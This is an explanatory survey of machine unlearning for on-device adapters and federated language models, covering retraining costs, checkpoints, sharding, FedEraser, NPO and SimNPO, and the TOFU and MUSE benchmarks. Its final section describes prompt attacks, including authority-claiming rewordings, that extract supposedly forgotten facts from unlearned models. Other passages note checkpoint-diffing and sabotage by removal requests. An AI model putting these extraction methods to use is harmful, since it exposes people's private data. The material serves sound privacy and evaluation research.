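time ≈ 0.0112 × 3N + 13 seconds

energy ≈ 0.04 × 3N joules

Training an adapter on one user's 405 product reviews took 1.74 hours and used 47 percent of a battery charge. Training on 987 reviews drained a full battery a little over halfway through. Most people in the film-tagging test had far less data, and their adapters took a median of three minutes to train.

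Ana's messages average 100 characters. At roughly four characters per token, her history has about 125,000 tokens, so retraining would take about 70 minutes and 15 kilojoules, or 27 percent of that phone's battery. The estimate depends on how the software builds the training examples. Geyko and colleagues put up to four of the user's earlier records into the prompt of each example. If Ana's app did the same, it would process about five times as much text, and retraining would take nearly six hours and more than a full charge. Either way, forgetting one message takes almost as much time and energy as forgetting a hundred, because the phone has to train on everything else.

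The electricity costs almost nothing, but Ana could not train overnight with the display off, because Apple's iOS lets an app use the graphics processor for training only while it is open on the screen. The phone also heats up and slows to about half its initial speed, mostly within minutes, and pausing to let it cool made the whole run slower. Training needed up to 4.1 GB of memory, and iOS shut the app down at around 6 GB.

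Training takes this much time and energy partly because the software is immature. Apple's machine-learning library contained a fast routine for one direction of the calculation, but it was faulty and nothing used it. Geyko and colleagues repaired it, which cut the 405-review run from 2.55 to 1.74 hours. Adapting only the last 24 of the model's 36 blocks made training another 34 to 45 percent faster and kept 91 percent of the film-tagging gain. Other software is much slower. With *MobileFineTuner* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an Android phone took 26 hours to fine-tune a model with only half a billion weights on a set of exam questions. It used 76 kilojoules, more than the iPhone's whole battery holds.

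Retraining works only if the phone still has the other messages. A messaging app usually keeps them, but if Ana's chats are set to delete after a month, a new adapter would lose whatever the old one learned from the expired ones. The app must also find every place where the conversation was used in training. With prompts like those in Geyko's tests, Ben's messages may appear in the examples built for other conversations, so after dropping the examples built for Ben's conversation, the app has to rebuild all the others. In the design by Zhong and colleagues, a server writes extra examples based on the user's messages, and any that drew on Ben's would have to be deleted too.

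### Going back to an earlier version

A phone could avoid some of this work by saving copies of the adapter, called *checkpoints*, during training. To remove the conversation, it would return to the last checkpoint saved before the conversation was used and repeat only the training that followed, without Ben's messages.

How much this saves depends on the order of the data. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, calculated how much of a training run a computer must repeat if the deleted items are scattered at random. With m items and a single pass through the data, the earliest one appears on average after a fraction 1/(m+1) of the run. With E passes, the same reasoning gives

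share to repeat ≈ 1 − 1/(E(m+1))

If an adapter is trained in three passes over a shuffled history, removing a single message means repeating about 83 percent of the training on average, and removing a 20-message conversation means repeating about 98 percent, so checkpoints are hardly worth saving.

Training in date order reduces the retraining needed to delete a recent conversation. Geng and colleagues gave 28 students a health assistant that ran entirely on their phones and used data from their smartwatches. Over three months, the phones updated each student's personal adapter at night, and such an update can use just the examples made from that day's new records. The researchers did not test deletion, but each nightly update is a convenient point to save a checkpoint. If Ana's phone had learned her 5,000 messages evenly over 90 nights and the conversation to be deleted took place 15 nights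 ago, the phone would have to repeat only 15 nights, or about 12 minutes of training by the earlier estimate. Forgetting a close friend entirely would mean starting again from the first night, because conversations with that friend run through the whole period.

Storing 90 copies of an 8 MB adapter takes only 720 MB, but the copies create a bigger privacy problem. Every checkpoint saved after the conversation contains its influence, so the phone has to delete all of them along with the current adapter. Until then, someone who steals the phone could compare the copies from before and after one night, as Guo and colleagues did with successive versions of a shared model, and the difference would come from a single day of one person's life. Weekly checkpoints would preserve less training but also reveal less.

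### Weakening part of the adapter

The remaining option is to edit the adapter directly. *U-CAN* (Wu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) does this without further training. It runs the forget set and the retain set through the model and looks for internal signals that respond strongly to the forget set but weakly to the retain set. It then shrinks the adapter weights attached to those signals, sparing the weights that matter most for the retain set.

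This needs no backward calculation, which took about twice as long as the forward one in Geyko's repaired software. One forward pass over Ana's messages would therefore take about a ninth as long as three full training passes, or roughly 8 minutes. That is an extrapolation, since Wu and colleagues ran their method on a server. Ana would still have to keep her messages, because the method needs both sets.

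Their results also show the weakness of approximate methods. They tested adapters that recommend films and measured how often the right film appeared among the model's first ten suggestions. On the interactions to forget, this rate was 23.8 percent before unlearning, 20.0 percent for a model retrained without those interactions, and 14.4 percent after their method. They count this last figure as better forgetting, but by their own definition the target is the retrained model, so their method overshot it. A model that does unusually badly on one set of data can reveal that somebody wanted that data gone. On the interactions to keep, the rate was 11.8 percent before unlearning, 11.3 percent after retraining, and 11.0 percent after their method, so the edit did little harm there.

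The table compares the three options for Ana's phone, with 5,000 messages and a conversation from 15 nights ago.

| Method | What the phone must have kept | Estimated time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the remaining messages | All other messages | 70 minutes | Exact |
| Return to a nightly checkpoint | The checkpoint and all later messages | 12 minutes | Exact |
| Weaken part of the adapter | The conversation and the other messages | 8 minutes | Approximate, no guarantee |

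For a single phone, 70 minutes is short enough that an approximate method is hard to justify, unless the user's old messages are gone.

### Shards and replay for shared weights

A task adapter trained on many people's records needs a different approach, since deleting it would take it away from everyone. *Sharded training* applies the idea of separate files to groups of people. The best-known version is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), a 2021 method. A developer splits the training data into, say, 20 shards and trains a separate model on each. The software combines the 20 models' predictions to answer a question. If someone asks for deletion, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained that person's data. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint after each one, so retraining can start from the checkpoint saved before that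 person's data was added.

Adapters reduce the storage that sharding needs, because all the shards can use the same base model and each adds only a few megabytes. The software could also add the adapters together, as Schneider and colleagues do with their subject adapters. It could then remove one shard exactly by subtracting its adapter, because that adapter had no influence on how the others trained. However, each adapter learns from only a twentieth of the data, which weakens what it learns and probably increases leakage, as smaller datasets did in Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' tests. The user files in the Separable Expert Architecture are the extreme case, with one shard per person and no combining.

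*Exact replay* keeps a single model and repeats its training from a checkpoint, leaving out the deleted data. X tested whether this can give exactly the right weights. The system logs everything that affects the calculation, including the order of the examples, the random numbers and the size of each training step. During replay, it replaces each deleted example with a blank that has zero weight, so the remaining examples keep their places.

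X deleted the chosen examples from the replay data and compared the result with a separate run in which the same examples had no weight. With 5 percent of the examples deleted, every parameter of a 2.8-billion-parameter model matched to the last bit. The result was the same for a model with 160 million parameters and a Llama model with about 1.2 billion. The two runs shared most of their code, so a bug could have affected both in the same way. Each experiment used one graphics processor in a fixed software setup, and X does not claim that the method would be exact on the many processors that developers use to train large models.

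For the smallest model, X also tried leaving out the deleted examples and closing the gaps. This gave different weights, although both runs used the same remaining data. Neither set of weights is more correct, since neither run used the deleted examples. A developer who promises a model "as if the data had never been there" therefore has to say which run they mean before anyone can check that the weights match bit for bit.

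The log is small, at 4 MB compared with an 11 GB checkpoint for the largest model, but replaying the training takes a lot of computing time. Replaying the 2.8-billion-weight run took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original, because the deleted examples were scattered and the replay had to start from the beginning. The table compares the average share of training that a developer would have to repeat, assuming that each person who asks for deletion contributed one example and that training made a single pass over the data.

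| Deletion requests handled together | Replay from an ideal checkpoint | 20 shards, without slices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 20 | 95% | 64% |
| 100 | 99% | 99% |

The shard figures come from 1 − (1 − 1/20)^m, the chance that at least one of m people is in a given shard. Sharding also handles people with many records better than replay does, because all of one person's records can go into the same shard and their number does not matter, whereas each additional record tends to make a replay start earlier.

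With a hundred deletion requests at a time, both methods amount to full retraining. A company with many users would do about as well by retraining on a fixed schedule and leaving out the data of everyone who has requested deletion since the last retraining, which the CNIL accepts. Sharding helps most if requests are rare or a company wants to answer each one quickly.

Both methods also require the developer to keep everyone else's training data for as long as the model is in use, and thieves or investigators could get hold of that private text. Exact replay also requires a log that lists every example by an identifier, including the deleted ones. X warns that an identifier can itself reveal who someone is, and suggests replacing it with a code that only the developer can interpret.

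## Removing one participant from a jointly trained model

Sharding and exact replay both need a developer who holds everyone's training data, and in federated learning nobody does. If four hospitals train a model together and one withdraws, it can delete its own records, but the other three still have a model that incorporates its updates. If the server has kept those updates, the obvious remedy is to subtract them from the model.

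### Why subtraction gives the wrong model

In a simple example, clients A, B and C jointly train a model with a single weight that starts at 0. The model fits A's and B's data best when the weight is 0, and C's data best when it is 9. In each round, every client moves the weight halfway to the value that fits its own data best, and the server averages the three changes.

| Round | Weight at start | A's change | B's change | C's change | Average | Weight at end |
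|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +4.5 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 | +3.75 | +0.75 | 2.25 |

Now C leaves. Because the server divides by three, C's updates added 1.5 to the weight in the first round and 1.25 in the second. Subtracting both from 2.25 leaves −0.5, but if A and B had trained without C, the weight would have stayed at 0. The −0.5 comes from A and B, whose second-round updates pulled the weight back down after C had moved it to 1.5.

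The error grows with training. After n rounds, subtraction gives 2 − n − 2/2ⁿ, which is correct only when n is 1. After ten rounds the weight has settled at almost exactly 3, because C's upward pull and the downward pull of A and B cancel out. C still contributes about +1 in every round, however, so subtracting all of its contributions gives about −8, which is much further from the correct value of 0 than the weight was before the subtraction.

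### Replaying the stored updates

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Unlearning*, call this problem the "forward coupling" of information between rounds. Their method, FedEraser, was the first designed to remove a client from a federated model. The server stores the clients' updates during training. When a client leaves, the server restarts from the initial model and repeats the training with the remaining clients' stored updates, correcting each update before applying it.

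For the correction, each remaining client trains briefly on the rebuilt model and sends a fresh update Û. The server combines the size of the old update U with the direction of the fresh one:

Ũ = ‖U‖ · Û/‖Û‖

The departed client still influences the old update size, though not the fresh direction. Suppose A and B have a target of 2, and C has a target of 8. The weight goes from 0 to 2 in the first round and to 3 in the second. A and B send no change in the second round because C has already moved the weight to their target. FedEraser therefore has a stored update of size zero for that round, and the rebuilt weight stops at 1. Training with A and B alone would have given 1.5, so FedEraser's result is approximate, though closer than the 0.67 from plain subtraction.

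Liu and colleagues' method is faster than retraining because the server stores updates only from every second round and the clients do half their usual training. Together, these should make it four times as fast. They tested it on small classifiers, for tasks such as reading handwritten digits and predicting income from census records, not on language models.

Storing every update is easy when only a few institutions train together. Four hospitals that train an 8 MB adapter for 60 rounds produce about 1.9 GB of updates. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (2024) notes that storing every update is often infeasible for large models or for systems with millions of clients. A Gboard round with 6,500 phones and a model of 2.4 million weights would produce about 31 GB. Google could probably store that much, but secure aggregation is designed to stop the server from seeing individual updates, and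 Google's service does not log them. An archive would also be a privacy risk, since Suliman and Leith recovered the words people had typed from updates like these.

FedEraser also needs the remaining clients to train again. Some later methods avoid most of this work. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (2023) describes one, FedRecover, in which the server estimates the remaining clients' new updates from their old ones and from stored versions of the shared model. The server must therefore store even more than it does for FedEraser.

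### Training the model to get worse at the forget set

Most methods for language models skip the history and train the finished model further. The simplest is *gradient ascent*. Ordinary training lowers the loss on a text, and gradient ascent raises it on the forget set, usually by minimizing

−γ · L(forget set)

where γ sets the strength. This objective has no lowest point. If fine-tuning raised the probability of "4417" after "mum's door code is" from one in ten thousand to one half, a good removal method would bring it back to about one in ten thousand. Gradient ascent keeps pushing past that point, and the changes it makes along the way can damage everything else the model does.

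*Gradient difference* adds a term that holds the model in place on the retain set:

−γ · L(forget set) + α · L(retain set)

*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) weakens the push as it succeeds. Write p for the probability that the model now gives to an answer in the forget set and p₀ for the probability it gave before unlearning. After some rearranging, the loss to minimize is

(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

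usually together with the same retain term. Here β controls how quickly the push fades. At the start, p equals p₀ and NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent with γ = 1. With β = 1, the push falls to 18 percent of that strength once the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and to 2 percent once it is a hundredth as likely. A variant called SimNPO does without p₀ and uses the average probability per token, so the push depends on how confident the model still is. Neither method has any information about what a retrained model would do, so they slow down without aiming at the right stopping point.

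In a federated system, the client that wants data removed usually has to run this training, because nobody else has the forget set. The client then sends the resulting update to the server like any other.

### What TOFU and MUSE measure

Researchers mostly test these methods on two benchmarks. TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers about their birthplace, parents' jobs, prizes and so on. GPT-4 made up the authors, so no model can have learned about them in its original training. As *KUDA* (2026) explains, testers fine-tune one model on all 200 authors and a second on all but the 1, 5 or 10 percent they plan to remove. If removal succeeds, the first model should then behave like the second.

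One of TOFU's main measures is the *truth ratio*, which compares the model's probabilities for false and true answers to the same question:

truth ratio = average probability of the false answers / probability of a reworded true answer

with both probabilities adjusted for length. A model that has learned that an author was born in Kuwait City gives a low ratio, and a model that cannot tell true from false gives a ratio near 1. *Model utility* measures what the model can still do. It combines nine scores, covering the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts, in a harmonic mean, which falls to nearly zero if any one of the nine does.

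MUSE uses longer texts. In the news part, a model must forget 0.8 million tokens of BBC articles while keeping another 1.6 million. In the books part, it must forget the Harry Potter novels while keeping related Wikipedia articles. MUSE separately measures how closely the model still reproduces the text it should forget, how well it answers questions about that text, and how well it answers questions about the material it should keep.

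### Thirty clients and ten rounds: Oblivionis

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *OBLIVIONIS*, combined joint training and removal in one system for language models. They simulated 30 clients on a single graphics card, with 10 percent of the clients taking part in each of ten rounds. In every round, one randomly chosen client asked for some of its examples to be removed. The clients shared LoRA adapters of rank 32.

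The system offers six ways for the server to combine updates. FedAvg is the plain averaging that Gboard uses, and FedProx adds a penalty that keeps clients close to the shared model. FedAvgM adds momentum, so each step keeps 90 percent of the previous one. FedAdagrad, FedAdam and FedYogi adjust each weight's step size according to its past changes. The five unlearning methods are gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and one that scrambles the model's internal signals. The published results cover the first four. The table shows some of these results for a Llama model with one billion weights when 1 percent of the authors are to be forgotten. The truth ratio is in brackets after the model's utility.

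| Version | FedAvg | FedAdagrad | FedAvgM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all authors | 0.50 (0.49) | 0.45 (0.62) | 0.48 (0.45) |
| Gradient ascent | 0.46 (0.61) | 0.40 (0.72) | 0 (0.05) |
| Gradient difference | 0.46 (0.63) | 0.42 (0.70) | 0.00007 (0.70) |
| NPO | 0.46 (0.62) | 0.41 (0.74) | 0.00003 (0.71) |
| SimNPO | 0.46 (0.65) | 0.42 (0.74) | 0.0002 (0.69) |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.51 (0.65) | 0.46 (0.67) | 0.47 (0.62) |

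Unlearning aims to match the retrained model, but Zhang and colleagues count a higher truth ratio as better and conclude that FedAdagrad and its relatives are the best at forgetting. FedAdagrad's truth ratio of 0.74 is above its retrained model's 0.67, and it had less to remove because its model's ratio was already 0.62 before any unlearning. Among the combinations in the table, FedAvg with SimNPO came closest on the truth ratio, equaling its retrained model's 0.65, though its utility was lower, at 0.46 against 0.51. Outside the table, FedYogi with gradient ascent matched its retrained model on both measures, with a utility of 0.46 and a truth ratio of 0.66. These differences are small for a test on two authors and 40 questions, so ranking the methods would need repeated runs.

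Momentum explains why FedAvgM failed. If the unlearning client sends the same update in ten successive rounds, a server that adds 90 percent of its previous step to each new one will move the model 6.5 times as far in the tenth round as in the first. Three of the four ruined models could no longer answer anything, yet their truth ratios were still around 0.7, better than the retrained model's by the researchers' standard. On the model with eight billion weights, FedAvgM was erratic even before unlearning. The fine-tuned model had a utility of only 0.21, and two of the unlearning methods raised this to more than 0.5.

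Unlearning was more stable when clients trained jointly than when one client trained and unlearned alone. Gradient ascent by a single client reduced utility to nearly zero, but when other clients took part, the model usually kept most of its utility. The exceptions were FedAvgM on the smaller models and FedAdagrad on the model with eight billion weights, where utility fell from 0.55 to 0. Joint training probably helps because the other clients' ordinary training offsets part of the damage in each round.

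The table shows how much of the removed data these methods leave in the model, measured on the news part of MUSE. The results are for Llama 2 7B with FedProx, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Reproduces the text | Answers questions about it | Answers questions to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all articles | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Gradient difference | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
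| Retrained without the articles | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

SimNPO moved the model 85 percent of the way to the retrained model in reproducing text, but only 38 percent of the way in answering questions about it. The model had mostly stopped reciting the articles but could still answer many questions about their contents. The question-answering result is the more worrying of the two, because a patient who asks a hospital to remove a diagnosis wants the fact itself removed. SimNPO also cut the model's score by a fifth on the material it was supposed to keep.

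The results for books are too strange to use. Models jointly trained on the novels reproduced little of them, scoring about 0.17, but after unlearning with NPO the score was between 0.94 and 1. The researchers attribute this to long texts and scarce training examples, but that would not explain why a model reproduces a book only after unlearning. The unlearned models may have started from a different version.

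With FedAvg, retraining without the forget set took 752 seconds, and the four unlearning methods took between 696 and 710. Retraining took only 6 to 8 percent longer and gave the exact result, although Zhang and colleagues call it too computationally demanding for practical use. These times raise the question of whether approximate unlearning was worthwhile in their test. It would save more time if a single request arrived after a long training run, which is the more common case for a deployed model.

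### Merging separate adapters for forgetting and keeping

The methods so far assume that one party can balance forgetting against keeping, but the client with the forget set may not have the retain set. In *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2025) have each client that wants something removed train an adapter on its forget set alone, while another client or the server trains an adapter on material to keep. The server then merges all the adapters in a single round, without further training.

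Their merging method, FULM, starts by grouping adapters that change the model in similar directions. Within a group, the adapters vote on each weight. The server drops very small changes, finds out whether the larger ones mostly raise or lower the weight, and averages those that agree. It then adds up the results of the groups:

Δ = Vote(group 1) + Vote(group 2) + …

Adding similar adapters would count the same change several times, and averaging unrelated ones would dilute each one. When Zhong and colleagues merged three groups of adapters, for biology, computer security and a Harry Potter novel, the model's knowledge of all three fell clearly while its general knowledge barely changed.

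Experiments on TOFU also showed that unlearning hurts the model's performance on data similar to the forget set. Training ran for up to five passes, and answers were scored by how much of the correct wording they contained.

| Passes | Authors to forget | Other invented authors | General facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| 3 | 71.0% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| 5 | 55.1% | 66.1% | 79.9% |

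By the fifth pass, the score on the other invented authors had fallen almost 24 points, while the score on general facts had fallen two. Removing one hospital's letters from a joint model is therefore likely to hurt its performance mainly on the other hospitals' letters, which it was built to handle, and a test of general knowledge would barely show the damage.

Shah, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *FIRM*, address a weakness in the addition step. A sum grows with the number of groups, so many requests at once can push the model too far. FIRM uses weighted averages instead. For each weight j, every client estimates an importance F(j), the average squared gradient on its own data, which is large if small changes to that weight strongly affect the client's text. The server then computes

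Δ(j) = γ · [ Σ Fᵢ(j)Δᵢ(j) / Σ Fᵢ(j) + Σ Fₖ(j)Δₖ(j) / Σ Fₖ(j) ]

The first fraction covers the forget groups i, the second covers the retain clients k, and γ scales the result. Suppose two forget groups would change a weight by −0.4 and −0.1, with importances 0.9 and 0.1, and the only retain client would change it by +0.2. The first fraction is −0.37, and the total before scaling is −0.17. However many groups or clients join, neither fraction can exceed its largest individual change in magnitude. FIRM uses only the most important tenth of the weights and can also shrink changes to weights that matter to the retain clients.

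The TOFU test tried to make a seven-billion-parameter model forget two authors. Five clients held eight questions each, and a sixth held material the model should keep. Scores again measure how much of the correct wording the answers contained.

| Version | Authors to forget | Other invented authors | Real authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 96.7% | 94.6% | 47.2% |
| FULM, weak setting | 71.9% | 95.5% | 44.7% |
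| FULM, strong setting | 43.7% | 67.8% | 23.2% |
| FIRM, strongest setting | 70.0% | 95.6% | 47.2% |

FIRM preserved what the model had learned about the other authors, but it never got the forget score below 70 percent. Shah and colleagues don't report how a model never trained on the forgotten authors would score, so it is unclear how bad this is. The score can be misleadingly high because answers repeat words from the question. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the correct answer is that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait. After unlearning, their model's answer has the wrong city but repeats the author's name and the country, and it still scores nearly 80 percent by this measure.

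On the Harry Potter questions, FIRM lowered the score of a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights from 50.6 percent to exactly zero. The model still scored 58.6 percent on a general knowledge exam, compared with 61.1 before and 57.5 for FULM. A score of zero is probably too low. In Zhang and colleagues' test on the same novels, models retrained without them scored about 15 percent on similar questions, since a model can guess some answers.

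These tests also do not remove a participant from a jointly trained model. Shah and colleagues fine-tuned their TOFU model in one place on data about all 200 authors, and their Llama model had learned about Harry Potter in its original training. Only the Oblivionis experiments trained the model jointly first, and in those, clients asked to remove some of their examples rather than all of them.

Most of FIRM's advantage over plain averaging seems to come from leaving out nine tenths of the weights, rather than from importance weighting. In a control on questions about hazardous biology and computer security, Shah and colleagues kept the same tenth of the weights and the same overall size of change, but counted every client equally. At the same level of forgetting in biology, the model scored 49.9 percent on the general exam with equal weighting and 49.8 percent with importance weighting. Estimating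 the importances took each client 16 minutes, compared with 38 seconds for training the adapter.

Requests that covered more subjects also did more damage. FIRM's general exam score was 52.7 percent with one subject to forget, 47.4 with two and 39.1 with three. FULM's fell from 54.2 to 24.0, no better than guessing. Shah and colleagues kept the settings fixed in this test, so careful tuning might have limited the losses.

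### Clients that are gone and servers that may not cooperate

*EFU* (Mohammadi, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2025) divides methods for removing a client's contribution from a federated model into passive and active ones. In passive methods, such as FedEraser, the client requests removal and takes no further part. In active methods, such as gradient ascent by the client, it sends one last update that undoes its contribution.

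Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* that an active method fails if the client has gone. A person whose phone was stolen no longer has the text, and neither does a clinic that closed and destroyed its records. An institution also can't train the model to forget a patient's letters if it has already deleted them, as the law may seem to require. Someone would have to keep the letters until the unlearning was finished and tested.

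FIRM has a related gap because it gives each client only one role per request, either forgetting or keeping. A hospital with one patient who wants to be removed and 20,000 who do not would need both roles, and Shah and colleagues leave that case to future work.

Passive methods depend on the server, which can delay or ignore a removal request, and a client that has left has no easy way to find out. The request also reveals who is leaving, which may be sensitive, for example if a clinic withdraws its data soon after a patient sues it. With an active method, even an unlabelled request can stand out, because an update that raises the loss looks different from ordinary training updates.

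Mohammadi and colleagues use *functional encryption* to hide the removal request and stop the server from skipping it. Each client encrypts its update so that the server can decrypt only the combined result of a fixed set of clients, so it cannot drop a single update or see which one contains a removal. They also add two terms to the unlearning objective, one that keeps the model's behavior on other data stable and one that limits changes to weights that matter little for the forgetting. Both make a removal harder to notice in the finished model. They tested the method on image classifiers but not on a language model. Accuracy on the forgotten data fell nearly to the level of guessing, and accuracy on other data stayed close to that of full retraining.

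Ng and colleagues warn that a malicious client could use removal requests to sabotage a shared model, for example by erasing what it learned about a rare disease that the other clients need it to recognize. A server that cannot tell removal from learning cannot refuse such a request. The encryption also does not ensure that the operator uses the new model or destroys the old one.

In joint training among institutions, the other participants also have old versions of the model. All of them would have to delete these copies, and the leaving hospital cannot check that they did. A participant who keeps the versions from just before and just after a removal could compare them. In their attack, Guo and colleagues looked for words whose probability had risen after a round of training. After an unlearning round, the same attacker would look for words whose probability had fallen, which would come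 mostly from the text being removed.

### Harm to the clients that stay

Removing one client's data can also remove what other clients contributed. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this with image classifiers in *Federated Unlearning in the Wild*. In one test, nine clients trained a model to recognize handwritten digits from three different image collections, and one client then asked to remove its zeros. Switching off the parts of the network that responded most to zeros reduced that client's accuracy on them from 99 percent to 0, as intended. Accuracy on zeros also fell to 0 for the other eight clients, who had not requested a removal.

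The researchers also had the client retrain without its zeros while the others kept their existing models. Its accuracy on zeros fell only from 99.0 to 97.9 percent, because the other clients still had zeros. Huang and colleagues count this as a failure to forget, but for privacy it is closer to the right result, since a model trained without this client would also recognize zeros.

The same reasoning applies to text. If three hospitals treat the same rare disease and one leaves, the model should lose only the details of that hospital's patients and still be able to describe the disease. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) proposes a method that removes only what the model memorized uniquely from the departing data and leaves the overlap with other clients' data alone. The paper reports results close to those of retraining, including for the remaining clients.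 *Computation and Communication Efficient Federated Unlearning via On-server Gradient Conflict Mitigation* (2026) raises the same concern, that removing a whole client can remove information the others need, and its method runs on the server to spare the clients the work.

Most earlier tests split one dataset among the simulated clients, so their images looked alike and harm to other clients was hard to detect. Huang and colleagues gave clients images from different sources, as real institutions would have, and found that existing methods performed poorly. In another of their tests, one uninvolved client's accuracy on the affected category fell by 26 percent, while two others improved.

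### Networks without a server

In some designs, devices send their adapters directly to each other, without a server to coordinate training. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Priority-Aware Learning-Unlearning Correction for Dynamic Decentralized LoRA Fine-Tuning* why removal is harder there. Nobody has stored past updates to replay. After many exchanges, each device has a mixture of everyone's changes and no record of who made them. Without a coordinator, the devices may not agree on what to remove.

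Their remedy is to mark each device's contribution in advance. In an ordinary adapter, training adjusts both small matrices, A and B. In this design every device i gets its own random matrix Aᵢ, which never changes, and trains only Bᵢ:

ΔWᵢ = BᵢAᵢᵀ

Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the devices' contributions barely overlap. To remove device i, the other devices delete the part of the shared adapter that lies along Aᵢ, which they can do without any history. With 4,096 dimensions and rank 8, each of the other devices would lose only about 0.2 percent of its own contribution, measured by squared size.

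This subtraction is cleaner, but it doesn't solve the problem from the one-weight example. While device i took part, the other devices adjusted their matrices to a model it had changed, and those adjustments remain after the deletion. Yang and colleagues therefore follow the deletion with more rounds of training. The devices can use only a limited amount of communication for these rounds, and much of the paper is about how to divide it.

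*A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (2023) describes an older design that avoids the mixture. Each client keeps its own model and small condensed copies of its neighbors' models, and combines their predictions. When a client leaves, only the clients in its cluster have to retrain.

### From invented authors to people's phones

The invented authors in TOFU have little in common with the people whose data trains a real joint model. Each invented fact belongs to one author, is written as a question and answer, and has a label that identifies what to remove. A real person's private facts are scattered across years of messages, and a client asking for removal can unlearn only the copies it holds, not those on relatives' phones.

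The number of clients also matters because it affects how much of the data one withdrawal removes. Five or 30 simulated clients fairly represent a small group of courts or hospitals, though not their data. TOFU's easiest setting removes the data on two of 200 authors, or 1 percent of the training data. If one of four hospitals withdraws, about a quarter of the data has to be removed, and none of these language model experiments removed that large a share from a jointly trained model.

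Most of these methods would not run on phones. FIRM's clients needed up to 38 GB of graphics memory, partly because the test kept two copies of the model loaded, and each client had to upload two files of 336 MB. A phone app can use only a few gigabytes of memory. Gboard's privacy protections would also defeat an active removal. If one phone sent an update meant to undo its earlier ones, Google's system would clip it and hide it in noise, as it does with every update, so the removal would have as little effect on the model as the original typing was allowed to have.

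## Testing whether unlearned data is gone

When an unlearned model stops giving a fact, either its weights no longer contain the fact, or they still do but ordinary questions no longer bring it out. The usual tests use only ordinary questions, so they can't distinguish the two cases. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), no standard test can do so reliably.

### High scores and leaked answers

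*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) compared six unlearning methods on TOFU, the benchmark of 200 invented authors. The researchers fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on all 200, then used each method to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them.

Four of the methods, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, change the model's weights. Oblivionis offers the first three. RMU scrambles the model's internal signals, and AltPO includes a reward for plausible wrong answers. The other two methods, SPUL and ICUL, leave the weights unchanged and add to the prompt. SPUL adds a trained sequence of numbers, and ICUL adds a set of examples that includes a wrong answer to the question.

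The main standard score, *forget quality*, compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the removed authors. For every question about those authors, the tester computes both models' truth ratios, which show how well a model tells true answers from false ones. A statistical test then finds the largest gap between the two sets of ratios:

D = maxₜ |F_unlearned(t) − F_retrained(t)|

F(t) is the share of questions with a truth ratio of at most t. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two sets came from the same distribution. A score of 0.999 means that the test found no sign of a difference, not that 99.9 percent of the facts are gone.

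The researchers also attacked the four methods that change the weights, in the test that removed two authors. A second language model asked the 40 questions about these authors in eight styles, and reworded and retried the ones that failed. A third model judged how much of the correct answer each reply gave away, from 0 to 1. The *attack success rate* is the share of replies that scored above 0.2.

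| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors | Attack success, 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | Not attacked |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | Not attacked |
| No unlearning | | | | 87.5% |

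Three methods scored between 0.919 and 0.999 on forget quality, yet their models revealed the facts almost as often as a model with no unlearning. RMU had lower scores and leaked the most. The two prompt methods failed as the number of authors grew, so the researchers did not attack them. Prompt methods can protect only a hosted service, since anyone who has the weights can leave out the added prompt.

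Forget quality is a lenient test when it covers only 40 questions. NPO's 0.919 corresponds to a largest gap of 5 questions in 40, and even a gap of 12 would give a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual threshold for a significant difference. With 20 authors there are 400 questions, which makes the test much stricter, and three methods still passed. The more basic problem is that forget quality uses the probabilities of answers written in advance, so a model can score well and still write the correct answer when asked.

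That may explain why even simple attacks worked. The simplest prompts did little more than ask the question and request a full answer, and they succeeded 77.5 to 82.5 percent of the time. Prompts that claimed special authority did slightly better, while multiple-choice questions did worst, at 45 to 70 percent. *BLADE* (2026) reports separate scores for the same methods on a model of the same size, from 0 for no leakage to 2 for the maximum. NPO scored 1.23 and SimNPO 1.83 after the removal of two authors, so both still leaked heavily. *BLADE*'s newer method scored 0.01.

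The attack success rate is also imperfect, because the judge counts partly right answers as leaks and sometimes counts wrong ones. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted an invented answer as a leak, such as the claim that an author's father was an architect when he was a florist. In the third, it had missed a real leak.

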